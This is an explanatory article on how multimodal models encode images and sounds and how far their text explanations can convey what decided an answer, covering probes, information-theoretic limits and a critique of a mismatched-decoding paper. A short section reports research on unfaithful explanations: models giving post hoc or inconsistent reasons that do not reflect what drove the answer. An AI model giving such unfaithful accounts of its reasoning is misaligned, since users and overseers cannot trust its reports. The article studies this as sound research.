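# What Multimodal Models Can and Cannot Put into Words about the Images and Sounds They Process

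## How a model turns an image or a sound into an explanation

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in images, sound or other signals as well as text. Models that pair images with text are called vision-language models, and those that pair sound with text are called audio language models. Many of them reply only in text. A user can give such a model an X-ray or a voicemail, ask a question about it, and then ask for the reasons behind the answer. The reasons usually read well, but how far a reader can trust them, and how much of the image or sound they could convey even at their best, depends on how the model turns its input into text.

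### From signal to text

According to the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), almost every vision-language model encodes raw signals into vectors, reasons over the vectors, and decodes the result into an output.

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The encoder cuts the grid into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer is a round of computation that updates every vector using information from the others. By the last layer, the vector for a patch of brown fur may also reflect that the fur belongs to a dog on a sofa.

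Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models with public weights. Most of them have a vision encoder with 150 or 550 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which processes the image in patches 16 pixels wide. The language model then receives the image as vectors, up to a limit of between 70 and 1,120 depending on the setting.

Sound goes through a similar process. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) describes an open audio language model that starts by converting a recording to a single channel sampled 16,000 times a second. The software then computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns the chart into vectors, one for every 40 milliseconds of sound.

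An adapter, often a single matrix multiplication, maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's vector space so that the language model can take them in. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that supplies a stable summary of the acoustics and a language model that handles meaning, context and the writing of text. The language model therefore writes the explanation without having processed the waveform itself.

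Language models work on tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list, which in Gemma 4 has 262,000 entries, and each entry has its own vector. The vectors from an image or a sound take their places in the same sequence, and engineers call them tokens too, but in a model like Gemma 4 they correspond to no entry in the list. They can take any value. The output has no such freedom. At each step the language model assigns a probability to every entry in the list, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. If *v* stands for the vectors from the image, *q* for the question and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ for the tokens of the reply, then

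p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, q)

The model uses this formula to generate an explanation, just as it would a recipe or a poem. Nothing in the formula singles out the computation that led to the answer.

### Models that learn several modalities together

Engineers have often built multimodal models by using an adapter to connect an encoder that already handles images to a language model that already handles text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this late fusion and contrasts it with "native" designs, in which a single backbone learns several modalities (kinds of signal) together. Some native models keep their encoders. Others, which the paper labels early fusion, have no separate encoder or adapter and take all the modalities into one network from the start.

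Encoders remain the usual choice for images, and some evidence supports this choice. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained matched models from scratch and found that those without an encoder did worse on questions about images, even with the same total number of parameters. The gap was widest on charts and on text within images, where small details matter.

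Gemma 4 12B is an early-fusion model. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, it replaces the vision encoder with a single matrix multiplication, plus positional information and normalization, and has no audio encoder. A single linear map turns each 40 milliseconds of sound, or 640 raw samples, into a vector of 3,840 numbers.

A model built without a separate encoder still seems to develop an encoding stage in its early layers. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B the same recordings alongside different texts and pictures, which hardly affected the vectors for the sound in the first 12 of the model's 48 layers. They also ran text, image and sound through those layers separately before joining them, and accuracy on questions that require both the picture and the sound stayed about the same. When they joined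 the modalities later than that, accuracy fell. The pipeline is therefore still a fair description of this model, provided that "encoder" means its early layers. Inkling-Small, the other model in the study, gave similar results on the questions. Both models have public weights, and the result may not carry over to closed models, on which outsiders cannot run such tests.

### Before the answer or after it

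*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of explanation using *I* for the image, *Q* for the question, *a* for the answer and *E* for the explanation. In a chain of thought, written *IQ → Ea*, the model gives its reasons before it answers, and in a post hoc explanation, written *IQ → aE*, it gives them afterwards. The "thinking mode" of the Gemma 4 models produces a chain of thought, since the reasoning trace comes before the reply.

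Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a chain of thought written before the answer can affect that answer, while a post hoc explanation comes too late to do so. Even so, a chain of thought may not contain the real reasons for the answer. The image vectors are present from the beginning and may almost completely determine the answer before the model generates any reasoning, in which case the reasoning only supports a conclusion already in place.

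Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found signs of this with text-only questions. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, and some models regularly gave arguments for the same answer, yes or no, both times. This happened with 13.49% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Both models are now old, and their rates differ too much to quote a single rate for chains of thought in general.

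Post hoc explanations are open to a different objection. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, repeats the argument that a model generates its self-explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to any information about how it reached that answer. This is a good argument against calling the explanation introspection, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false. The image is still in the context, and a model that processes the same vectors a second time may well arrive at the same detail.

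### Plausibility, faithfulness and explanatory content

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either one without the other. For images and sounds, a third property, explanatory content, also matters. It is how much a reader can learn from the explanation about the features of the input that affected the answer.

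An invented example shows how these come apart. A vision-language model receives a photograph of a white mug and answers that someone has repaired it. Suppose that the answer in fact hung on a single feature, a thin band near the handle where the glaze reflects the light a little more dully than elsewhere. Here are three explanations that the model might give:

- "Something about the surface near the handle looks different." This is faithful and nearly empty. It would not help a reader to find the band, or to guess what the model would make of another mug.
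- "A line of yellowed glue runs around the base." This is detailed and plausible, and there is no glue in the photograph.
- "There is a chip in the rim." Suppose that there really is one. The sentence is then true of the mug, and a chip is a decent reason to suspect a repair, but it had no effect on the answer. The explanation is still unfaithful.

The chip is the easiest case to miss, because checking the explanation against the picture will not expose it. He and colleagues propose two scores. Visual Fidelity does this kind of check by breaking an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image and counting how many a second model confirms. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the competing answers. In their opening example, a model says that a photograph shows noon, when the right answer is afternoon, and cites the shadows and a clock on a building without giving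 the time on the clock. The scores can help someone who cannot see the photograph, but they do not test whether the model relied on the clock.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model that bases its diagnosis only on the doctor's notes, while its explanation also highlights regions of the X-ray. A clinician would take the highlighting to mean that the model had found signs of pneumonia in the X-ray.

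Explanatory content is harder to score. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) comes close to measuring it by testing whether an explanation helps a second model predict what the first one will do. It found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for the language models it tested. The remark about "something near the handle" is faithful, but it would presumably score close to zero on such a test.

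### Four places where evidence can be lost

Suppose the mug's owner asks the model for its reasons, and the reply doesn't mention the dull band. This failure can have four different causes, but it looks the same from the outside in every case.

**The encoder discards it.** The band may be too faint or too narrow to leave a trace in the vectors. Some losses happen before the input reaches any neural network. When the software behind Audio Flamingo Next reduces a recording to one channel at 16,000 samples a second, it removes all frequencies above 8,000 hertz and any stereo information about the direction of a sound. No later stage can recover what was removed. Researchers can use information theory to set an upper bound on how much the vectors could hold. They find out what the vectors do hold by training probes on them or trying to reconstruct the input from them.

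The adapter can lose evidence too. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) reports that 40 to 60% of the nearest-neighbor rankings among images changed when vectors passed through the adapters of the models it examined. This doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost, since the language model might be able to undo the change. The study also tested for loss more directly by trying to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the adapter's output.

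**The language model cannot use it.** In this case, called the accessibility gap, the vectors contain the band but the language model cannot draw on it when it writes. Researchers detect the gap by pairing a probe with a direct question and looking for cases where the probe succeeds and the model's own answer is wrong. The direct question is needed because a model may leave out a detail simply because it wasn't asked about it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) could read nearly every attribute of simple scenes from the internal vectors of three vision-language models whose one-word answers carried about one bit. But the models were answering yes-or-no questions, so their short answers don't show that they were unable to describe the other attributes.

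**The vocabulary has no term fine enough.** English has few words for finishes between "matte" and "glossy". A model can combine its 262,000 tokens into any text, including a measurement or a page of description, but English lacks a short, established expression that readers would understand in the same way. To test for this, researchers can ask the model to draw the visual feature or pick out a matching sample. If it can do either but still cannot describe the feature, the words are probably the bottleneck, though drawing may depend on different parts of the network. Tests on readers check whether a description is enough for someone to identify the right picture.

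**The explanation names something else.** The model could have described the band but wrote about yellowed glue instead. To detect this, researchers change or remove the input. They might retouch the photograph to remove the band, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with what the explanation named. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses a variant in which the model first predicts how it would answer if the image or text were removed or supplied, and the experimenters then make that change and check the prediction. Because such tests compare one output with another, some researchers hold that they establish only self-consistency. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise treat consistent behavior as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

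### What a probe does

A probe is a small classifier or similar test that researchers apply to a model's internal vectors while leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind is linear. If *h* is the vector at some layer and *y* is a property of the input, such as the pitch of a voice, the probe's estimate is

ŷ = Wh + b

and training adjusts only *W* and *b*. If the estimates are good on examples outside the training data, the layer holds information about the property, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

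Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, trained linear probes at every layer of Gemma 4 12B. They scored the pitch probe by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was −0.02 for the vectors that enter the first layer, rose to 0.93 at layer 4, and fell to 0.24 at the last layer. As a control, they trained the same probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these did no better than guessing.

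Despite the score of −0.02, the vector very probably contains the pitch, because 3,840 numbers have ample room for 640 samples of sound, but a weighted sum cannot extract it. A low score can thus mean that the probe was too simple, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly treats whether information is present and whether it can be read linearly as separate questions. A more powerful probe would miss less, but some of its success would come from its own computation rather than from the vector. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers disagree on which risk to accept.

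High scores can also mislead, because a probe may pick up a correlated property instead of the intended one, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out. For example, a probe for grammatical category may actually be detecting the specific word. Similarly, a probe for repaired mugs could be detecting the mugs' age.

The standard objection is that even a perfect probe shows only that someone can read the information out of the model, not that the model uses it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that the vectors may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to remove it and see whether the output changes.

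In a text-only experiment on Gemma 2 9B, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features that a truth-detecting probe weighted most heavily with those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the probe's top features were in both groups. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing randomly chosen features flipped 1%.

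## How much a sentence can carry about a picture or a sound

A few lines of text can hold far less information than a photograph or a recording. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, makes it possible to calculate how much less, and its limits apply to every model and every reader. These limits alone don't show that text cannot explain what a model saw or heard, because explaining an answer can take much less information than rebuilding the image.

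### Bits, nats and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity before learning its value. If *X* takes the value *x* with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47. A quantity with *N* possible values has the most entropy when all of them are equally likely, and then H(X) = log₂ N. Some authors use the natural logarithm instead, which gives the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

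Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains after someone learns *Y*. Mutual information stays the same when *X* and *Y* are swapped, so a text can never carry more information about an image than the text's entropy.

Suppose one program computes *Y* from *X*, and another computes *Z* from *Y* with no other access to *X*. By the data processing inequality, I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). The second program, however sophisticated, cannot restore information about *X* that the first one lost.

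A text of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* entries can carry at most *N* log₂ *V* bits. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of limit to written reasoning in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. With Gemma 4's 262,000 entries, the limit is 18 bits per token, or 720 bits for a 40-token explanation. Real text carries much less because grammar and meaning make many tokens predictable.

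*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) counts about 15 bits for a text token and 40,960 bits for an internal vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each. The second figure measures storage. As Chen and colleagues note, internal vectors may also contain noise and spurious correlations, so the useful information in them could be far smaller.

### Rebuilding a sound from 47 labels

The limit is easiest to calculate when the text follows a fixed scheme. In *Communicating Sound Through Natural Language*, Rossi and Rodolà (2026) built a system in which two language-model agents, both running GPT-5.3-Codex, send each other short sounds as English sentences. The sending agent's program measures 47 acoustic features, such as how quickly the sound starts, how fast it dies away, and its energy in each of 24 frequency bands.

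The program then sorts each measurement into a named interval. For root-mean-square energy, a measure of loudness, the names are "whisper" (below 0.02), "hushed" (0.02 to 0.10), "mid-power" (0.10 to 0.30), "forceful" (0.30 to 0.55) and "thunderous" (0.55 and above). Labels for the frequency bands combine a level with a nickname for the band, so a sound with a great deal of energy between 510 and 630 hertz is labeled as having "an overwhelming quack".

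The sending agent writes a sentence containing the labels. It may add words for grammar, but it may not drop, merge or paraphrase a label. The receiving agent extracts the labels from the sentence, and its program synthesizes a sound to match them.

Let *S* be the original sound, *L* the list of labels and *S̃* the rebuilt sound. The receiver works from *L* alone, so the data processing inequality applies:

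I(S; S̃) ≤ I(S; L) = H(L) ≤ log₂ (number of possible lists)

The middle equality holds because the sound determines its labels, so H(L | S) = 0. The last step uses the maximum entropy of a variable with that many values. Longer sentences do not raise the limit, because the receiver uses only the labels.

If each of the 47 features had five labels, there would be 5⁴⁷ possible lists, and the limit would be 47 × log₂ 5, or about 109 bits. But in the published vocabulary, 46 of the features have five to seven labels and pitch has 289, so the limit is about 128 bits.

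One second of 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples per second takes up 256,000 bits, roughly 2,000 times as many. But these raw bits measure storage, and a second of silence takes up just as many. The 128 bits are also a maximum that real sounds will not reach, because the labels are not independent. For instance, seven of the features have the label "unpitched", and a sound without a pitch presumably receives all seven.

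Rossi and Rodolà tested the system on samples under two seconds long from tracker music, a format that stores a song's notes together with the short recordings that play them. The receiver recovered every label from the sentence, but the sounds it rebuilt were less exact. When the researchers measured those sounds, about 72% of the features fell in the intended interval. Letting the receiver adjust its synthesizer and try again raised this to about 74% at the usual setting of 64 attempts, and to about 84% with many more.

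They blame the synthesizer for the shortfall, which is convincing because all the labels had arrived. But the percentages compare the rebuilt sound with its labels, not with the original recording, so a sound could score 100% and still differ from the original in everything that the 47 features leave out. For speech, that would include the words and the speaker's identity, though the system is not meant for speech.

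### Captions and image codes

The idea of compressing an image into text is older than this system. Weissman (2023), in *Toward Textual Transform Coding*, traces it to a summer 2018 experiment with high-school interns. One intern described an unfamiliar photograph over text chat, and another rebuilt it from the description while sharing the unfinished picture on screen. For most types of image, human judges preferred the reconstructions to WebP, a standard image format, at a similar number of bits.

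Weissman compares words to the frequencies into which engineers break down a sound, and gives white noise as an example. Breaking white noise down into frequencies does not make it simpler to describe, but language can describe it in two words. Those words would satisfy almost anyone who wanted to know what a picture of white noise shows, though they do not give the value of a single pixel. The lecture-based paper also presents the capacity limit as a privacy guarantee, since nobody can learn more than *k* bits about an image from a description that compresses to *k* bits.

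Gong and Gong (2026), in *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, put numbers on the difference. They estimate that a thirty-word caption carries about 100 nats, or 144 bits. Their own compressed code for an image of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 2,500 nats, and they say that a codec aiming at faithful reconstruction spends several times more. Longer captions carry more:

| Average length of caption | Estimated entropy | Share of the image code |
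|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 30 nats | 1.2% |
| 20 words | 72 nats | 2.9% |
| 45 words | 150 nats | 6% |
| 90 words | 275 nats | 11% |
| 178 words | 525 nats | 21% |

None of these figures depends on whether the captions are true. If a captioning model always wrote "green" for red objects and "red" for green ones, its captions would have the same mutual information with the images as if it had named the colors correctly. The limit describes the best possible reader, who would know about the swap and could undo it, while a reader who didn't know would get the colors wrong.

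*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of the monkey visual system, includes a rough check on what long captions preserve. Gemini 3.0 Pro described photographs in enough detail that someone could, in principle, reconstruct them, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 made new pictures from the descriptions. The new pictures resembled their originals more than they resembled randomly chosen photographs, as measured by a separate vision model. A short caption such as "a brown dog on a sofa" would probably pass this test too, so passing it is weak evidence that the long captions preserved much detail.

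### Why the bits in a picture say little about its description

Gong and Gong also prove that a code can be ideal for pixels even though its first half contains nothing about the caption. Their proof uses an "image" made of two independent numbers, *A* and *B*, each drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. *A* varies much more than *B*. The caption states only whether *B* is positive, so it carries 1 bit.

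The code has to make the squared error of the reconstruction as small as possible at every length. If it spends *R* nats on a number with variance σ², the remaining error is σ²e^(−2R). Each additional nat therefore does the most good on whichever number has the larger remaining error, and at the start that is *A*. The code should spend nothing on *B* until the error in *A* has fallen to the variance of *B*, which takes

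R* = ½ ln (σ²_A / σ²_B) nats

Suppose the variances are 10,000 and 1, so that R* is about 4.6 nats. The first half of a 9.2-nat code then describes *A* alone. Since *B* is independent of *A*, a reader who stops there knows nothing about the caption, even though no other code of about 4.6 nats would reproduce the "image" more accurately. With a larger ratio of variances, the same is true of a longer code.

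This proves only that such cases exist, and photographs may not be among them. Photographs vary most in lighting and broad areas of color, which captions seldom mention. When Gong and Gong trained a code on real images to reconstruct pixels, the first quarter of the code contained an estimated 0.68 nats of information per token of the longest caption. When they trained a code to put the captions' content first, its first quarter contained 1.97. So the effect on real images is large but far from total.

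A feature can matter a great deal to the answer being explained even if it takes up almost none of the image, as with the band of dull glaze on the repaired mug.

### How little an explanation may need to convey

The comparison of 100 nats with 2,500 applies only if the text has to replace the picture. An explanation only has to convey what decided the answer, which may be very little information. If a model marks a voicemail as urgent whenever its loudness exceeds some threshold, the deciding fact takes at most one bit. Naming the one feature out of 47 that mattered, and one of five labels for it, takes log₂ 47 + log₂ 5, or just under 8 bits, well within the 43 bits that the eight-word captions in the table carry.

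Pointing to parts of an image takes more information, and the amount depends on how finely the explanation divides the image. *The Query Channel* (2026) studies this for explanations that researchers compute by repeatedly querying a model with random parts of a picture hidden and recording how its output changes. Dividing the picture into more regions increases the number of bits the explanation requires, and once that number exceeds what the queries can supply, no method can recover the explanation.

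The same arithmetic applies to an explanation in words. Picking out 10 regions from 100 takes about 44 bits, and picking out 40 from 400 takes about 184. A 45-word caption has an entropy of 216 bits, so in principle it could specify either selection, although English is a clumsy way to list regions.

A sentence's low capacity is an obstacle when the model's answer depends on thousands of small contributions with no pattern that would shorten the list. Any explanation of reasonable length can then only summarize them. This can happen, but claiming that it does for a given model and question requires evidence, and the size of the image file is not evidence of it.

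The limit is also less strict for a reader who has the picture. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) derive upper bounds on how often a listener can recover a speaker's meaning from the words alone, and test them on data that includes descriptions of colors. They divide the listener's uncertainty into a part that context can remove and a part that nothing can remove. For example, "near the handle" tells someone holding the mug much more than it tells someone who has only the words.

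### Words that are too coarse

A more serious limit is that one word can cover values the model treats differently. Suppose the threshold in the voicemail example is 0.22, so the model marks a message with a loudness of 0.28 as urgent but not one with a loudness of 0.15. In Rossi and Rodolà's vocabulary, both are "mid-power", since the label covers everything from 0.10 to 0.30. An explanation that cites "mid-power" loudness is true and names the right feature, but the reader cannot tell from it why the model treated the two messages differently.

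If loudness is spread evenly over the interval, 40% of "mid-power" messages lie above the threshold. A reader who knows the label and the threshold still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1, about which side a message falls on. The receiver in their system starts its synthesis from the interval's midpoint, 0.20, which would place every such message below the threshold and be wrong for the 40% above it. Although the code has a capacity of more than 100 bits, it leaves almost all of this one-bit question unresolved because its labels divide the scale in the wrong place.

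Moving the boundary between "mid-power" and "forceful" from 0.30 to 0.22 would fix this without more capacity, since the number of labels would stay the same. But people settle the meanings of their words long before anyone trains the model, so there is no reason to expect its thresholds to match those meanings. A new word could fit the threshold exactly if readers learned it.

It is harder to say how much coarse words reduce accuracy in practice. In *Beyond Silent Letters*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2024) converted five properties of recorded speech (the average and variation of volume, the average and variation of pitch, and the speaking rate) into levels such as "low" or "very high". A language model then had to choose among six emotions using only these words. It scored 27.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, when each property had three levels, and 27.9 when each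 had five. Random guessing would have scored 16.7, and conventional classifiers given the numbers scored 32.0.

The difference of about four points may have causes other than the use of words, because the classifiers were also a different kind of program. Going from three levels to five raised the capacity of the description from 7.9 bits to 11.6 but improved the score by only 0.3, which suggests that coarseness was not the main problem.

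### Numbers and longer text

A model can write "0.28" instead of a word like "mid-power", and each further digit adds at most 3.3 bits of information. Numbers remove the problem of coarse vocabulary, as long as the model can measure what it reports.

Audio language models mostly cannot state the acoustic properties of a recording accurately. In *AcoustiClaim*, Lin, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models and Gemini 3.8 Flash for ten acoustic quantities, including pitch, speaking rate and the ratio of speech to noise. They varied the wording of the request and used two sets of recordings, one of overlapping talkers in noise and one of meetings. They then compared the models' numbers with instrument readings.

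This gave 207 combinations of model, quantity, wording and recordings. In 49 of them, the model produced fewer than five different numbers. For the other 158, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between stated and measured values, which is 1 if both put the recordings in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation exceeded 0.3 in only eight, five of which were Gemini estimating pitch. In all but three of the 158, repeating one well-chosen number for every recording would have been at least as accurate as the model's answers.

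The recordings were difficult, and Gemini ran at its lowest thinking setting, but the speech-to-noise ratio could be estimated from the audio. A system that Lin and colleagues trained for this task gave estimates that had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true values, while none of the five other models got above about 0.3. A reader would take "14 decibels" from any of those five as a measurement, so "rather noisy" would be less misleading.

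One possible reason is how models learn to write numbers. *Beyond Discrete Tokens* (2026), a paper on measurements in ultrasound images, points out that training treats the next token as a choice among categories and doesn't explicitly account for how far off a number is. If the correct digit is 2, then 3 and 9 both count as wrong tokens, even though 3 is closer.

Models also have trouble connecting a number to what it stands for in a picture. *StateBind* (2026) gave vision-language models photographs of measuring instruments, each with two candidate readings. The majority vote of three models was right about 76% of the time when the candidates appeared as numbers, and 91% of the time when the researchers drew the same values at their places on the photographed scale. People had worked out those places by hand, so the models no longer had to match the numbers to the scale themselves.

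Longer text does not make up for a missing measurement. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, for the angles of finger joints in photographs of hands. Its answers were off by 39.3 degrees on average. When it reasoned step by step first, the error grew to 139.3 degrees, and many of the angles were impossible for a finger. With three worked examples in the prompt, the error fell to 20.0 degrees.

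The model's internal vectors already contained the angles, which a linear probe could read with an error of 7.3 degrees. After light additional training on 2,000 images, the model's written answers had an average error of 7.5 degrees, although about one in eleven were still off by more than 20 degrees. Text could express the angles from the start, so the original failure looks more like what information theorists call mismatched decoding, in which a receiver interprets a signal by the wrong rule.

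## Information that is present but that the language model cannot use

A probe could read the angles of finger joints from the vectors of the small model that misstated them. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) argues that we should expect such failures because a language model that learned from text interprets vectors by a rule that suits text, so it cannot use much of what they contain about voices and pictures. Billa's experiments are good evidence that there is a gap between what the vectors contain and what the model can use, and that training can narrow it. They are much weaker evidence for the paper's theory of what determines the size of the gap.

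### Mismatched decoding

In information theory, a receiver must work out which message a sender chose from a signal that the channel may have distorted. Shannon's channel capacity theorem assumes that the receiver uses the best decoding rule for the channel. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) surveys what happens when the rule is fixed and possibly wrong, either because nobody knows the channel exactly or because the best rule would take too much computation. The receiver scores each possible message and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores don't fit the channel, it can pick the wrong message even when the signal identifies the right one perfectly.

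In Billa's version, the signal is the set of vectors from an image or sound, and the receiver is the language model. The model's score for an answer is the probability it gives that answer, and this scoring rule does not change after training.

Generalized mutual information (GMI) measures how much a receiver can recover with a given rule. Let *S* be a property of the input, such as the emotion in a voice, let *Z* be the vectors, and let q(s, z) be the model's score for the value *s* when it receives the vectors *z*. Then

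GMI = sup_{t ≥ 0} E[ log ( q(S, Z)ᵗ / E[ q(S̄, Z)ᵗ | Z ] ) ]

The numerator contains the score of the true value. The denominator contains the average score of a random value S̄, drawn without regard to *Z*. The exponent *t* makes all the scores sharper or flatter, and "sup" means that it takes whatever setting gives the highest result, so a model that is merely too cautious loses nothing. When the scores match the true probabilities, GMI equals the ordinary mutual information I(Z; S), and no other scores can make it larger. Billa defines the accessibility gap as the difference:

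accessibility gap = I(Z; S) − GMI

Suppose a voice expresses anger, joy, sadness or calm with equal probability, and the vectors identify the emotion exactly. Then I(Z; S) is 2 bits. Suppose also that the language model can tell energetic emotions from quiet ones but cannot tell apart the two emotions in each pair, so for an angry voice it gives anger and joy a probability of 1/2 each. The true emotion scores 1/2 and a random one scores 1/4 on average. The ratio is 2, so GMI is 1 bit and the gap is 1 bit. If the model gave all four emotions the same probability for every voice, GMI would be zero and the gap would be 2 bits, even though a probe could identify every emotion correctly.

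Billa describes GMI as a ceiling that the language model can never exceed, but Scarlett and colleagues describe it as an achievable rate, meaning that a receiver with this rule can recover at least that much if the sender uses a suitable code. *Mismatched Decoding* (2013) notes that a second known rate can be strictly higher than GMI, and that the true capacity can be higher still. The encoder and adapter correspond to the sender, so if engineers train them to produce vectors that suit the language model's rule, the model may recover more information without any change to the rule.

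The formula printed in Billa's paper also differs from the standard one, apparently by mistake. It compares the true vectors with random vectors that belong to the same correct answer. The result can never be positive, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. A bound of the same kind also holds for the standard formula, at least with *t* fixed at 1.

### A limit on the loss

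Billa's main theorem concerns what happens to GMI when the language model receives vectors from images or sounds instead of vectors from text:

|GMI_text − GMI_non-text| ≤ (1 + e^(LD)) · L · W₁

*W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two kinds of vectors. If we picture each kind as a pile of sand, it is the average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. *L* is the language model's sensitivity, the most that the log-probability of a token can change when a vector moves by one unit. *D* is the width of the region containing the vectors. The theorem assumes that the prompts and correct answers are the same for both kinds of input.

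If the vectors from a recording were identical to those from its transcript, the language model would do equally well with both. The further the recording's vectors lie from those of text, and the more strongly the model reacts to each unit of distance, the more its performance could drop. Billa estimates that the language model is about 30 times as sensitive to this distance as a linear probe, and thinks this explains why a probe can still read vectors that the language model cannot use.

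But the theorem only sets a maximum on the loss, so the loss can be small even when the product of *L* and *W*₁ is large.

The maximum is also too high to exclude anything. The product *LD* ranges from about 10 to 150 in Billa's measurements, which makes the exponential factor extremely large. A narrower estimate of the region reduces the factor to between 20 and 1,100. But even with a vocabulary as large as Gemma 4's, a token can carry at most 12.5 nats, and the smallest value of *L* · *W*₁ in the study is 13.4 before it is multiplied by any factor. Billa accepts that the bound is loose for speech and uses *L* · *W*₁ mainly to rank models.

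### What the probes found

Billa tested five models, each with a language model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ultravox v0.6 and Qwen2-Audio take speech, and both use Whisper, an encoder from a speech recognition system. LLaVA-v1.5 takes images and uses CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The other two are Prismatic models, which have the same language model and type of adapter. One uses DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, and the other uses SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions.

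Linear probes measured what was readable at four points: the encoder's output, the adapter's output, the middle of the language model and its last layer. At the last layer of Ultravox, a probe identified which of 40 people was speaking 55.6% of the time (chance is 2.5%). At the last layer of the DINOv2 model, a probe chose among 69 object categories with 79.2% accuracy (chance is 1.4%). Between the adapter and the last layer, the accuracy of probes for spoken words nearly doubled in both speech models, rising from 27.9% to 53.5% in Ultravox.

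The paper's figures only partly support its summary that the failure lies in decoding rather than encoding. With a set of 91 actors, the speaker probe for Ultravox scored 50.8% at the encoder, 19.6% at the adapter and 13.7% at the last layer, so most of the readable information was lost before reaching the language model. In Qwen2-Audio, the speaker probe still scored 96.1% at the adapter with the 40 speakers, then fell to 58.9% inside the language model. The emotion score did not fall there (87.4% at the adapter, 87.7% at the end).

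Billa writes that *L* · *W*₁ ranks the models correctly by how much they lose. The paper's tables do not support this:

| Model | *L* · *W*₁ | Property | Change in probe accuracy, adapter to last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 162 | speaker (40 people) | −8% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | 53.7 | object category | +2% |
| Prismatic with DINOv2 | 20.2 | object category | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 19.1 | speaker (40 people) | −39% |
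| LLaVA | 13.4 | object category | +5% |

The paper's text attributes the 39% drop to Ultravox, which would fit the theory, but its tables show that drop for Qwen2-Audio, whose product is about an eighth of Ultravox's.

The Prismatic pair also contradicts the ranking, since the SigLIP model has both the larger product and the better results. Billa attributes this to its language model responding more strongly to vectors that resemble text. Consistent with this, the distances from text are almost the same (47.9 for SigLIP and 50.4 for DINOv2), while the sensitivity is 2.8 times as high for SigLIP. But if high sensitivity can mean that the model makes good use of its input, the theory has a problem, because a product that counts all sensitivity as potential harm cannot rank models by harm.

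Probe accuracy is in any case an indirect measure of what the model can use in its output. Two other experiments come closer.

### Removing the directions that text does not use

The vectors that leave an adapter form a cloud in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the cloud is much wider in some directions than in others. Billa gives each direction an alignment score:

ρ = (variance of text vectors along the direction) / (variance of image or sound vectors along it)

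Suppose the vectors from recordings have a variance of 50 along one direction and 4 along another, while the vectors from text have variances of 2 and 6. Dividing the text variance by the recording variance gives scores of 2/50 = 0.04 and 6/4 = 1.5. Billa classes a direction as non-text if its score is below 0.5, so only the first direction is non-text here. Removing it means setting every vector's coordinate along it to zero, which turns (7, 1) into (0, 1). This deletes 50/54, or 93%, of the variance in the recordings' vectors.

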